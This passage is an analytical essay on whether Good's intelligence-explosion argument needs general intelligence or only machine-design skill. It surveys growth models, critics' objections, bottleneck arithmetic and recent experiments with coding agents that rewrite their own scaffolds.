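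So far the supply of computing power has stayed fixed. AI systems could also help to increase it, but they would need a wider range of abilities. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and training methods for new AI models.
- In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways of making them.
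- In the chip production loop, they help to build more chips, including the factories that make them.

The authors expect developers to automate the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory. Software improvements alone might be enough for an explosion. If they are not, software and chip technology together might be, and if those also fall short, all three loops together might still produce one.

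In Ord's equation, progress can accelerate if AI systems improve both chips and software, even when improving software alone would not be enough. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, so that *r* is 0.7 with software alone and progress slows down. Now suppose AI systems also improve chips, so that computing power doubles whenever *A* doubles. Each doubling of *A* then brings four times as many AI researchers instead of twice as many. The exponent becomes 1 + 2λ − β, or 1.2, and progress accelerates. This calculation leaves out the long delays in developing new ways of making chips.

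Each wider loop also requires more of the machines. A software explosion needs programming, mathematics and good judgement about experiments. Better chips also require physics, chemistry, several kinds of engineering and experiments on real materials. To expand the whole supply chain, machines would have to plan factories, negotiate with suppliers, arrange power and manage construction, or leave that work to people.

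At that point the required range of abilities starts to look like Good's "all intellectual activities". It still leaves out some, such as poetry, but it adds the physical work of building and running a chip factory, which his definition doesn't cover. An ultraintelligent machine could design the factory and direct the work, but it would need people or robots to carry it out.

A narrow starting point is therefore most plausible for a software explosion, which has the shortest cycles but also the fewest ways around diminishing returns. If software progress stalls, an explosion would require abilities that AI researchers do not need.

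### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have written a similar distinction into their safety frameworks, the policies that tie stronger safeguards to particular capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a category for "AI self-improvement", separate from those for biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that, over a sustained period, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

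Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set separate thresholds for AI research in their 2025 frameworks. A model could cross any of these thresholds while still being worse than people at many other tasks, so the companies can act before an ultraintelligent machine exists. Ord suggests also tracking speed by requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later training on tasks with checkable answers.

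## The view that machine design cannot be separated from other abilities

Growth models and company safety thresholds both assume that skill at AI research can develop well ahead of other abilities. Several critics doubt this, arguing that designing better machines draws on most other abilities and on the work of a whole society. If they are right, the machine described by the design-only premise either could not exist or would achieve little by itself.

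### Civilisation as the inventor

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that inventions come from civilisations rather than single minds. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes the essay passage by passage. The seed AI Chollet argues against has general problem-solving ability slightly above the human level, so his objection applies to general machines as well as narrow ones.

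Chollet calls intelligence "situational", meaning that a mind works only together with a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he points out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. On this view, improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not by itself make a factory produce more.

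Chollet applies the same reasoning to invention. Billions of brains have built up books, mathematics and computers over thousands of years, and this system may one day produce an AI more intelligent than a person, which no individual could do. He concludes that the AI could not build a better one, "no more than any of us can".

This conclusion makes Chalmers's condition for self-improvement much harder to meet, because the machine has to design machines better than the whole civilisation behind the project that built it, not just better than the project itself.

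### Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet denies that any intelligence is general, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns in them, whereas the real world has many. His example is a coin with an unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

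(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at about two-thirds. A program that always answers 73% does slightly better if the coin happens to have that bias, but worse with most other coins. A person is more general still and can spot a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, while the rule's estimate approaches one-third. Some methods are therefore more general than others in the world as it is, which is all that Good's definition requires.

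Yudkowsky's main example of a single system overtaking civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had worked out. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Large groups think less efficiently than their size suggests, and Yudkowsky asks why building an AI should be the one problem on which a single system cannot overtake them.

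One possible answer is that Go is unusually easy to practise, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. Someone designing an AI system has to train and test it, which takes time and computing power, and no rule determines which of two systems is more intelligent. This makes progress slower, but not impossible. As Yudkowsky says, Chollet shows that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not whether it needs three days or three decades.

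AlphaGo Zero is an awkward example for both sides. It surpassed what humans had collectively learned about Go while having no other abilities, and defenders of the design-only premise would like to see the same in machine design. But AlphaGo Zero could not have designed a system like itself, so it does not show that machine design can be separated from other abilities.

### People and their tools

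In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding argues that machines already help to build machines. He describes human ingenuity as one component in a large system of tools, some of which have long done calculations that no person could. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that people working together with software and vast stores of knowledge are already superhuman intelligences.

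Naam's example is the chip maker Intel. Its engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips make those computers faster, so they can run better simulations and take over more of the design work. Intel therefore improves its own ability to design chips, yet it has not far outpaced the rest of the world. Naam says Intel's growth slowed as it got larger, like that of most big technology companies.

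Intel is better evidence about improvement loops that include people than about fully automated ones. Its engineers' brains stayed the same while everything around them got faster, so the case does not show what would happen if their brains improved too. Company growth is also a poor measure of design ability because it depends on the size of the market. The chips themselves improved roughly exponentially for decades.

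Vinding expects other limits on progress to appear if AI removes the human one. With a million times as many programmers, hardware production and energy would soon hold progress back, and the task would again be to improve the whole economy. He adds elsewhere that many machines already run at 15 to 40% of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only a couple of times at most.

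Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, came close to testing the idea with a small team. Hanson describes the case in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the published version of his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up. It had not become unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concludes that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributes the failure mainly to a slow loop, in which each improvement did little to speed up the next. Both explanations fit this one case, so it does not show which is right.

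The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen took the social view furthest in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper. He argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the world through senses and movement, so a closed system could not improve itself to superhuman levels. He expected superhuman intelligence to be a property of a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the global brain. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether one machine surpasses people at design, because no single machine or person does the designing.

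### Whether improvement is a single skill

Hanson's doubt that intelligence amplification is a single skill also bears on machine design. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), a blog post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he imagines someone who discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to improve both the theory and everything about himself, and soon rules the world. The story is silly because "better" covers so many unrelated things, and Hanson thinks "intelligent" is nearly as broad. He allows that many abilities can improve together in one case, when a drug that dulled them all is taken away.

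Hanson's post *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book, extends the objection to innovation. A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, and he doubts that one small project could improve so many of them faster than the rest of the world. He also doesn't think innovation is a topic "where one can usefully specialize much", because a project that wanted to become much better at learning would have to become better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. He compares the hope to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it.

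Hanson is arguing here against an explosion within one project, but he accepts that smarter machines may greatly speed up the whole economy. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he says the fear of a sudden takeover by one AI assumes a new method of self-improvement that works across a very wide range of tasks.

Large neural networks make such a method easier to imagine than it was in 2011. Training a bigger network on more data can improve its translation, programming and medical knowledge at the same time. Hanson has replied that even the best learning systems contain a lot of structure, and that broader systems will need more of it.

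A line of machines in which only design ability grows is logically possible, but it seems an unlikely product of good AI research whether or not Hanson is right. If he is right, "machine design" is a name for hundreds of skills, and a machine that excels at all of them is already broad. If he is wrong, and one learning method can produce many abilities, a machine that improves the method will tend to produce broad successors even if it is narrow itself.

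### What researchers do all day

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US occupational survey and judged which ones need only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Six did, and only one of those was among the five most important. The other tasks included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They also had a language model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. Many needed complex use of a computer or physical presence as well as reasoning.

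They conclude that AI able to take over research completely could already do most other jobs. They therefore expect AI to automate much ordinary work, with large and visible effects on employment, before it fully takes over science. The *AI 2027* scenario has the opposite order, with AI mastering research before most other things.

Medical science suits this argument better than AI research does, because AI researchers do not dissect tissue and run most of their experiments on computers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, divides the core work of AI research between two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, monitor experiments and build datasets. A machine could do all of this without a body.

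A machine that designs other machines would still need planning, judgement and the ability to keep a long project on track, all of which are useful in most office jobs. Toner and colleagues also list what an AI company does around its research, such as raising money, hiring staff, and buying and managing hardware. How general the machine must be therefore depends on what counts as AI research. If only the software work counts, Erdil and Barnett's argument makes it likely that the machine could do a wide range of desk work, but it doesn't show that the machine could nurse a patient or run an election campaign.

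### Two separate conclusions

The conclusion that narrow skill at machine design would not lead to an intelligence explosion is easily confused with the conclusion that a machine able to do all of AI research would already be nearly general.

The claim that machine design requires general ability and the claim that a narrow machine could not start an intelligence explosion could each be true without the other. A machine that is hopeless at diplomacy might do all the mental work of AI research, yet fail to start an explosion because it has to wait years for each new chip factory. Alternatively, a machine working alone might have to be general, while a narrow machine might still start an explosion with people doing whatever it cannot.

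The two conclusions also differ on whether Good needed the word "all". If a narrow skill is not enough, he needed the generality premise, and the versions of his argument that drop it fail. But if the ability to do all of AI research brings near-generality with it, he could have left the word out, because the design-only premise, applied to the whole of machine design, would imply something close to the generality premise. This reverses the direction of Good's inference, which went from generality to design ability.

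The second conclusion is not an argument against an explosion. If AI research takes broad abilities, it follows only that a machine would need broad abilities to start one. Chollet's argument goes further than either conclusion, because it would also rule out an explosion started by a general machine. It therefore cannot show that a narrow machine would fail to start one because it lacks generality.

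"Nearly general" is also weaker than Good's definition, since a machine could do all of AI research without far surpassing anyone. But it cannot have a serious weakness at any part of the research. One commenter in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion of *AI 2027*, interprets the scenario's milestones as requiring a superhuman AI researcher to outperform people at every research task, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest.

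### The bottleneck arithmetic

How much a missing ability matters depends on how much of the work needs it. Suppose a project would take people ten years, and a machine can do nine-tenths of the work. Even if the machine finishes its share instantly, people still need a year for the rest, so the project goes at most ten times faster.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the machine does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

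1/[(1 − p) + p/s].

| Share the machine does | Machine 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When 90% of the work is automated, increasing the speed-up of that part from a hundredfold to unlimited raises the overall pace by less than 10%. Automating 99% of the work raises the maximum overall speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. At that stage, broader abilities help far more than greater skill at the tasks the machine already does.

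Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that the slow part of the work is making decisions that an AI's earlier experience does not cover, which people therefore have to make. Research is full of such decisions. If they take up a twentieth of the original time, no amount of AI help can make the work more than twenty times as fast.

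In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times as fast but whose computers are ordinary. He suggests they might make progress 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, everything except thinking must then have accounted for only about 2% of the original time. That seems far too little for a field that spends weeks on training runs, but Yudkowsky expects the researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner.

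That is a real weakness in the simple arithmetic, which keeps the amount of slow work fixed. Good judgement about which experiments to run can reduce the number needed. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In their standard formula, when σ is below 1, speeding up a share *p* of the work without limit raises the total pace by at most

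(1 − p)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0.5. For a machine that does nine-tenths of the work, the limit on the overall speedup is 2.7 times if σ is 0.3, 10 times if it is 0.5, and about 215 times if it is 0.7. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for σ, the elasticity of substitution, between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If thinking and experiments each count for half of AI research, that value limits the gain from unlimited thinking to about five times. They say a software explosion would then "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold, though they acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. This limit does not appear in the growth equation behind estimates like Eth and Davidson's, because the equation counts only research labour. In a model of the whole economy, the economists Jones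 and Tonetti similarly find that automation speeds up growth only slowly, because output depends on the "weak links", the tasks that people still do.

These limits apply to the pace of improvement, not to how far it can go. A series of machines that needs people for a tenth of each design can still far surpass human intelligence, but no more than ten times as fast as people could have managed on their own. "Explosion" may be the wrong word for improvement at that pace.

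### Filling the gaps

A defender of the design-only premise can answer that people or specialist systems can do whatever the machine cannot.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI systems and their human colleagues as one research system. The self-improvement loop can be nearly complete with many people still in it, as long as they can evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. As the AI's output rises, however, human review and the capacity for experiments can become the limit. A team that can check 100 results a week can keep up with a machine that produces 90, but not with one that produces 9,000. More results will then help only if they become easier to check or the machine gets better at choosing which ones to pass on.

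People can therefore fill a gap in a machine's abilities well when their part of the work does not grow with the machine's. Negotiating a lease for a data centre, for example, takes about as long however many experiments run inside it. But more experiments produce more unexpected results, which people would then have to interpret.

Even the first kind of work becomes a limit if the process is to keep accelerating. In the ten-year project, people's share takes one year. For the maximum pace to double, that time has to halve, and after ten doublings it must be less than nine hours. People can help start an explosion this way, but they cannot keep doing anything close to their original share of the work.

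Specialist systems avoid this problem because they can speed up too. Their weakness is coordination, as it is for the designer of specialists. In another post in *Our Future*, Hanson quotes two critics of Drexler's AI services. Richard Ngo objects that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts. Rohin Shah expects a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once people can build one. Hanson answers from the economics of firms, where a company does best to keep tightly coordinated work in-house and buy the rest from outsiders. By the same reasoning, a specialist can lay out a chip from a clear specification, but finding out why a training run failed may require knowledge of the data, the code and the hardware at once, which would favor a single system that has all three.

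Some gaps are physical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that there is a limit to how fast work such as making better chips can go, whoever directs it, so it will slow any self-improvement loop that depends on it.

The gap-filling reply is therefore strongest for the early stages of a software explosion, when people still have time to check the results and the missing tasks are easy to hand over. If specialists later fill all the gaps, the reply refutes the claim that an explosion cannot start from a narrow skill. But the machine and its specialists can then do everything AI research requires, and together they have much of the breadth that Good's definition requires.

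## The view that neither premise is enough

Good's argument requires one better design to lead to a long series of them, whether the machine is a generalist, a specialist or a specialist with helpers. Several critics think the argument fails at this step under either premise. Both premises compare the machine with people, but neither establishes how hard the next improvement will be or how much the machine will gain from it.

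David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025; online May 2024) makes the fullest case for this view. Thorstad reads Good as making a claim about general intelligence. Other critics doubt that the concept makes sense, or that machines will ever have much of it. Thorstad takes these doubts seriously but accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one far above that level, so Thorstad grants less than the definition requires, but his argument does not depend on the difference. He denies that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level.

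### The Turing example

Chalmers's argument needs the proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence. To support it, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the two differed relatively little in design capacity, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. A small difference in capacity therefore seems to have led to a large difference in what they designed.

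Thorstad objects that the thesis concerns intelligence while the example concerns design capacity. In his view, plenty of people alive at the time were more intelligent than Turing but had far less talent for designing intelligent machines. If greater intelligence always brought a proportionate ability to design such machines, those people should have been better at it than he was. Thorstad names none of them, and there may not have been many, but even a few would be enough to make his point. Turing's training and interests surely explain part of what he achieved.

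Chalmers's argument works for any capacity that amplifies itself, so an obvious repair is to leave out intelligence. He could say that a small difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in the design capacity of their machines. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines did not obviously have any design capacity. He adds that the gap between Turing and an average person was not obviously small, since Turing's designs are evidence that it was large.

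The thesis compares two ratios, so it matters how much better Turing was than other people. A machine 50% better than theirs would support the thesis if he was 10% better at design, but would count against it if he was a thousand times better. The other failure is more serious. An early computer designed nothing, so Turing's G′, the design ability of the best machine he could build, was at or near the bottom of the scale, as was everyone else's. The example therefore gives no evidence that G′ rises with design ability.

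Thorstad also objects that Chalmers takes his example from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Even a perfect example from that period would not show that the thesis still holds after dozens of generations of machines.

Good did not use the Turing example. Conflating intelligence with design capacity affects his argument only from "even better machines" onwards, where he needs each successor to be a better designer but gives no evidence that it would be. Defenders of the design-only premise avoid this conflation because they never have to mention intelligence, but they also cannot use the Turing example, which was Chalmers's main evidence.

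The best reply for defenders of Good's argument is to make a weaker claim. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, an answer to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, treats a single scale of intelligence as inessential and argues from programming ability instead. It denies that the argument depends on whether a gain in programming ability *always* brings a corresponding gain in the ability to improve it. Turing's more intelligent contemporaries are a counterexample to "always", but they do not rule out a link that holds for one kind of machine over a limited range.

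### Getting better at getting better

Walsh distinguishes intelligence at a task from the ability to improve that intelligence, and he considers this distinction one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. Chalmers remarks that once people have produced an AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh questions this because progress on learning algorithms has been neither especially rapid nor easy, and an algorithm often reaches a level at some task beyond which no amount of tuning helps. Human scores on raw IQ tests also rose only slowly over the past century, and Walsh says that improving one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

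In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies that a machine superior in all domains is also superior at AI research, a reply that Good's definition allows. But he concedes that the possibility of the machine improving its intelligence further "remains a speculation", and that Walsh's objection is probably the strongest of the six he discusses.

A machine can surpass people at AI research and still have little left to gain from it. Suppose a machine invents a learning algorithm that needs half as much data, something its makers had tried and failed to invent. It is plainly better than they are at improving learning algorithms. Its successor, trained with the new algorithm, learns to recognise speech from half as many recordings. But the successor will be better at inventing learning algorithms only if a shortage of data was limiting the first machine.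 If something else was, the successor is no better at inventing them than the first machine and faces a harder problem, because the easier discovery has already been made.

Walsh's argument therefore does little to weaken Good's claim that the machine could design a better one, or the same claim about a design-only machine whose skill includes improving learning algorithms. It does weaken the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

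In a later version of the argument on Scroll.in, Walsh adds that the intelligence needed to start a runaway process could be well above the human level, in which case people might not be smart enough to build the first machine. Good's definition partly allows for this, because "far surpass" puts the starting point well above the human level. But the higher the starting point, the more Good's argument depends on his guess that doubling the cost of a human-level machine would be enough to reach it.

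### Improvements that get harder

Thorstad's objections about growth apply equally to a general machine and to a specialist designer. The main one is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept doubling the capacity of its chips only by spending vastly more on labour and capital. Thorstad accepts that machines would cope better than people with the growing body of knowledge a researcher has to master. But he thinks easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problems, not because of who works on them, so machine researchers would face the same difficulty.

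He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow the process, and that past acceleration is a poor guide to the future. His example is a 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He thinks sustained explosive growth would be so unusual that its defenders need strong evidence for it.

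Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reaches a similar conclusion after explicitly dropping generality. He argues that the only abilities that matter for an intelligence explosion are those that concern improving intelligence itself. He then changes one assumption in Bostrom's equation, which divides design effort by the difficulty of improvement. Bostrom's explosive case has effort rising with intelligence while difficulty stays the same. Benthall lets both rise:

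dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

Here *I* is intelligence, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. As *I* grows, *b* and *d* matter less, and the rate approaches a/c. A machine ten times as intelligent then puts ten times the effort into a problem ten times as hard and improves no faster than before, so intelligence still grows without limit, but only linearly.

Benthall expects further improvement to become harder because intelligent action depends on prediction. A machine can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. But its calculations cannot be more than perfectly accurate, its hardware limits their speed, and without data it has no sound basis for changing its assumptions. To keep improving, it eventually needs more hardware and data from outside.

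This argument is strong for a machine with no access to the outside world. A machine with access could order chips and run experiments, and the limits on accuracy and speed may be far above anything people have reached. Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at planning purchases and collecting data as well as at design, while a machine specialized in design would need help with the other tasks.

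Rising difficulty also does not necessarily slow progress. Chips improved exponentially for decades while each improvement became harder, because effort grew fast enough to compensate. In the growth equations for automated research, better AI supplies the extra effort, and progress accelerates if that effort outweighs the difficulty. Thorstad's evidence shows that this condition is hard to meet, but not that AI research fails to meet it. Good does not mention the condition in his passage.

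### Computer chess

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to challenge Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% against them. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially.

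Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess, with exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bringing only linear gains in its design ability. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and over a time *T* it would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. Suppose intelligence starts at 10 and grows each year by its natural logarithm, which is about 2.3 at first. A hundredfold increase would take about 171 years, and the yearly gain would still be only 6.9 by then. Exponential growth from the same starting rate would take 20 years. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design is like chess in this way, based on his knowledge of computational complexity, the study of how much more one can achieve with more computing resources, but he does not say that it must be.

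One reply is that the straight line comes from the choice of scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the player's strength. Statisticians define strength so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If ratings rise in a straight line, strength rises exponentially. Felten put the rise in ratings at about 50 points a year, which means strength rose by 33% a year, or about 5,600-fold in thirty years. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential.

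Felten's readers had made the same objection in 2018. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, he agreed that the two scales make identical predictions but defended Elo as more natural. Chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation uses it to sort players into classes 200 points wide. That supports using Elo to rank human players, but it is a weak reason to expect machine design to follow the same scale.

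Playing strength is not obviously the right scale for design either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, accepts that strength measures the odds of winning a game on a true ratio scale. The scale loses this meaning outside games. If one model beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but it is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

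Even on Ord's scale, the chess record gives little support for an intelligence explosion. At the rate Felten gives, computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows about a millionfold in thirty years. Chess strength grew 5,600-fold over the same period, partly because of better algorithms, so 10% more computing power brought at most about 6% more strength. If machine design had the same returns, with 10% more intelligence raising the speed of improvement by 6%, intelligence would grow much faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially.

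The record also contains no feedback loop. People built the chips and wrote the programs, and no chess program used its strength at chess to design the next one. The record shows how performance responded to larger inputs, but Good's argument also requires machines to use their greater ability to design better machines.

Chess also has a ceiling. Felten cites research that puts the rating of perfect play at around 3600. The best programs were then rated 3400 to 3500, and he expected growth to stop within a few years on either scale. Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but the ceiling remains. Critics would do better to ask whether machine design has a ceiling close to the human level than whether past progress was linear.

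Good says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, so Felten has to show only that it might not, and he does. His objection is weaker against Good's claim that the machines would leave human intelligence far behind, since *T* log *T* eventually passes any level. Gaining that lead would take much longer than in an explosion.

### What each side can still defend

A defender of the generality premise can give up the intelligence explosion and keep much of Good's conclusion, because people could leave inventing to an ultraintelligent machine even if its successors were hardly better. The growth objections do not affect this argument, but the defender must still explain how a machine could come to far surpass every person at everything. If it did so by improving itself, the defender has to answer Thorstad's objections. Good thought people would build and teach it, which avoids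 those objections but makes the generality premise much more ambitious.

The design-only premise has no such fallback, because if a line of specialist designers levels off early, people remain ahead at everything else. Its defender does better to argue for a limited run of improvement than for an endless one. Thorstad allows that early research often has constant or increasing returns, and that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten modest advances beyond current knowledge. A few dozen generations of steady 10% gains would make machines far better at design than the people who started the process.

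Whether the gains would last that long is a question of fact. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that a system can become better at making improvements for a few generations without sustained acceleration. It calls for researchers to track several generations together and measure the gain in each, the time and resources it took, and whether the improvement carried over to other domains. Ord is doubtful too, although his point about Elo helps the defenders. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he says recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he still finds the possibility credible.

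## What current AI systems show about machine design as a separate ability

Until machines could do some of the designing, people could only argue about how long gains in design ability last. Since 2025, some researchers have built AI agents that rewrite their own software, and others have given AI systems real research problems in machine learning. These experiments provide evidence about whether a better designer produces successors that also design better, and whether skill at designing machines can exist apart from other intellectual abilities.

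### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called a scaffold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such an agent edit its own scaffold. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

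The experiment starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, a program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

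On SWE-bench, which asks agents to make changes to real software projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves finer editing tools, made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best attempt. The SWE-bench score roughly matched that of the best open-source agent people had designed for the test, but fell short of the scores of the best commercial agents.

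The experiment changed only the scaffold and kept the language model fixed. The evolved scaffold also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the experiment, the original scaffold solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved scaffold solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements in the offspring could not improve the designer. Its gains tapered off quickly. This is evidence that better coding agents made better changes, at least over one run of about two weeks. We can conclude little from it about an explosion, because many agents share a parent, so 80 rounds amount to far fewer than 80 generations, and a percentage score that has reached 50 can only double once more.

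The experiment relies on what Zhang and colleagues call a "key assumption", that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. In Chalmers's terms, G is the agent's coding ability, and G′ is the coding ability of the best agent it can produce. The control run suggests that G and G′ generally rise together, but it doesn't show how closely.

### High scores and good descendants

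Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how closely the score that guided the search was related to the best score among an agent's descendants. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, the similar system SICA, and their own new system, then compared the two scores for every agent with descendants in the finished family trees.

The correlation between an agent's own coding score and its descendants' best scores was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA. It would be 1 if coding ability and the ability to produce better coders went together perfectly. Squaring the correlations shows that an agent's own score accounts for between 8% and 20% of the variation in its descendants' best scores. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that stagnated, while some weaker agents had descendants that improved more.

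Their own system therefore judges an agent by the pooled test results of its family, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 12 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 18 of 30. A scores higher than B, but A's family passes 45% of its tests and B's passes 55%, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent. These family pass rates correlated with the descendants' best scores at 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot.

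The better guide reduced processor time more than it improved scores. Both systems started at 40% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The new system reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, but the new system used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the new system raised the score of an agent built on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Here too, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed.

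The weak correlations count against strict tracking between G and G′, which allows no exceptions. They also give quantitative support to Thorstad's objection that ability and design ability can differ. But they probably understate how closely the two are related. Each agent took only some of the tests, so its score was partly luck. All the agents in a tree also used the same model with similar scaffolds, so they probably differed little in ability. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor predictor of who scores most, even though it strongly affects who becomes a professional. Similarly, a small lead in coding may reveal little about how an agent's descendants will perform, while a large lead matters a lot.

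### Improvement outside coding

Coding agents have an unusual advantage in improving themselves, because editing a scaffold is a coding task. Getting better at writing poems would not make an agent better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hyperagents* to explain why earlier systems did poorly outside coding.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a fixed procedure, written by people, to decide what an agent should work on next. In a newer system, one part does the task and another, the improver, rewrites both parts. The improver can also change that procedure.

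Zhang and colleagues gave the system two tasks at once: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing the reward rules that train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, its median accuracy on papers was 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewer program that people had designed. Its score on the robot task rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward rule. The paper score started at zero mainly because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to use that format.

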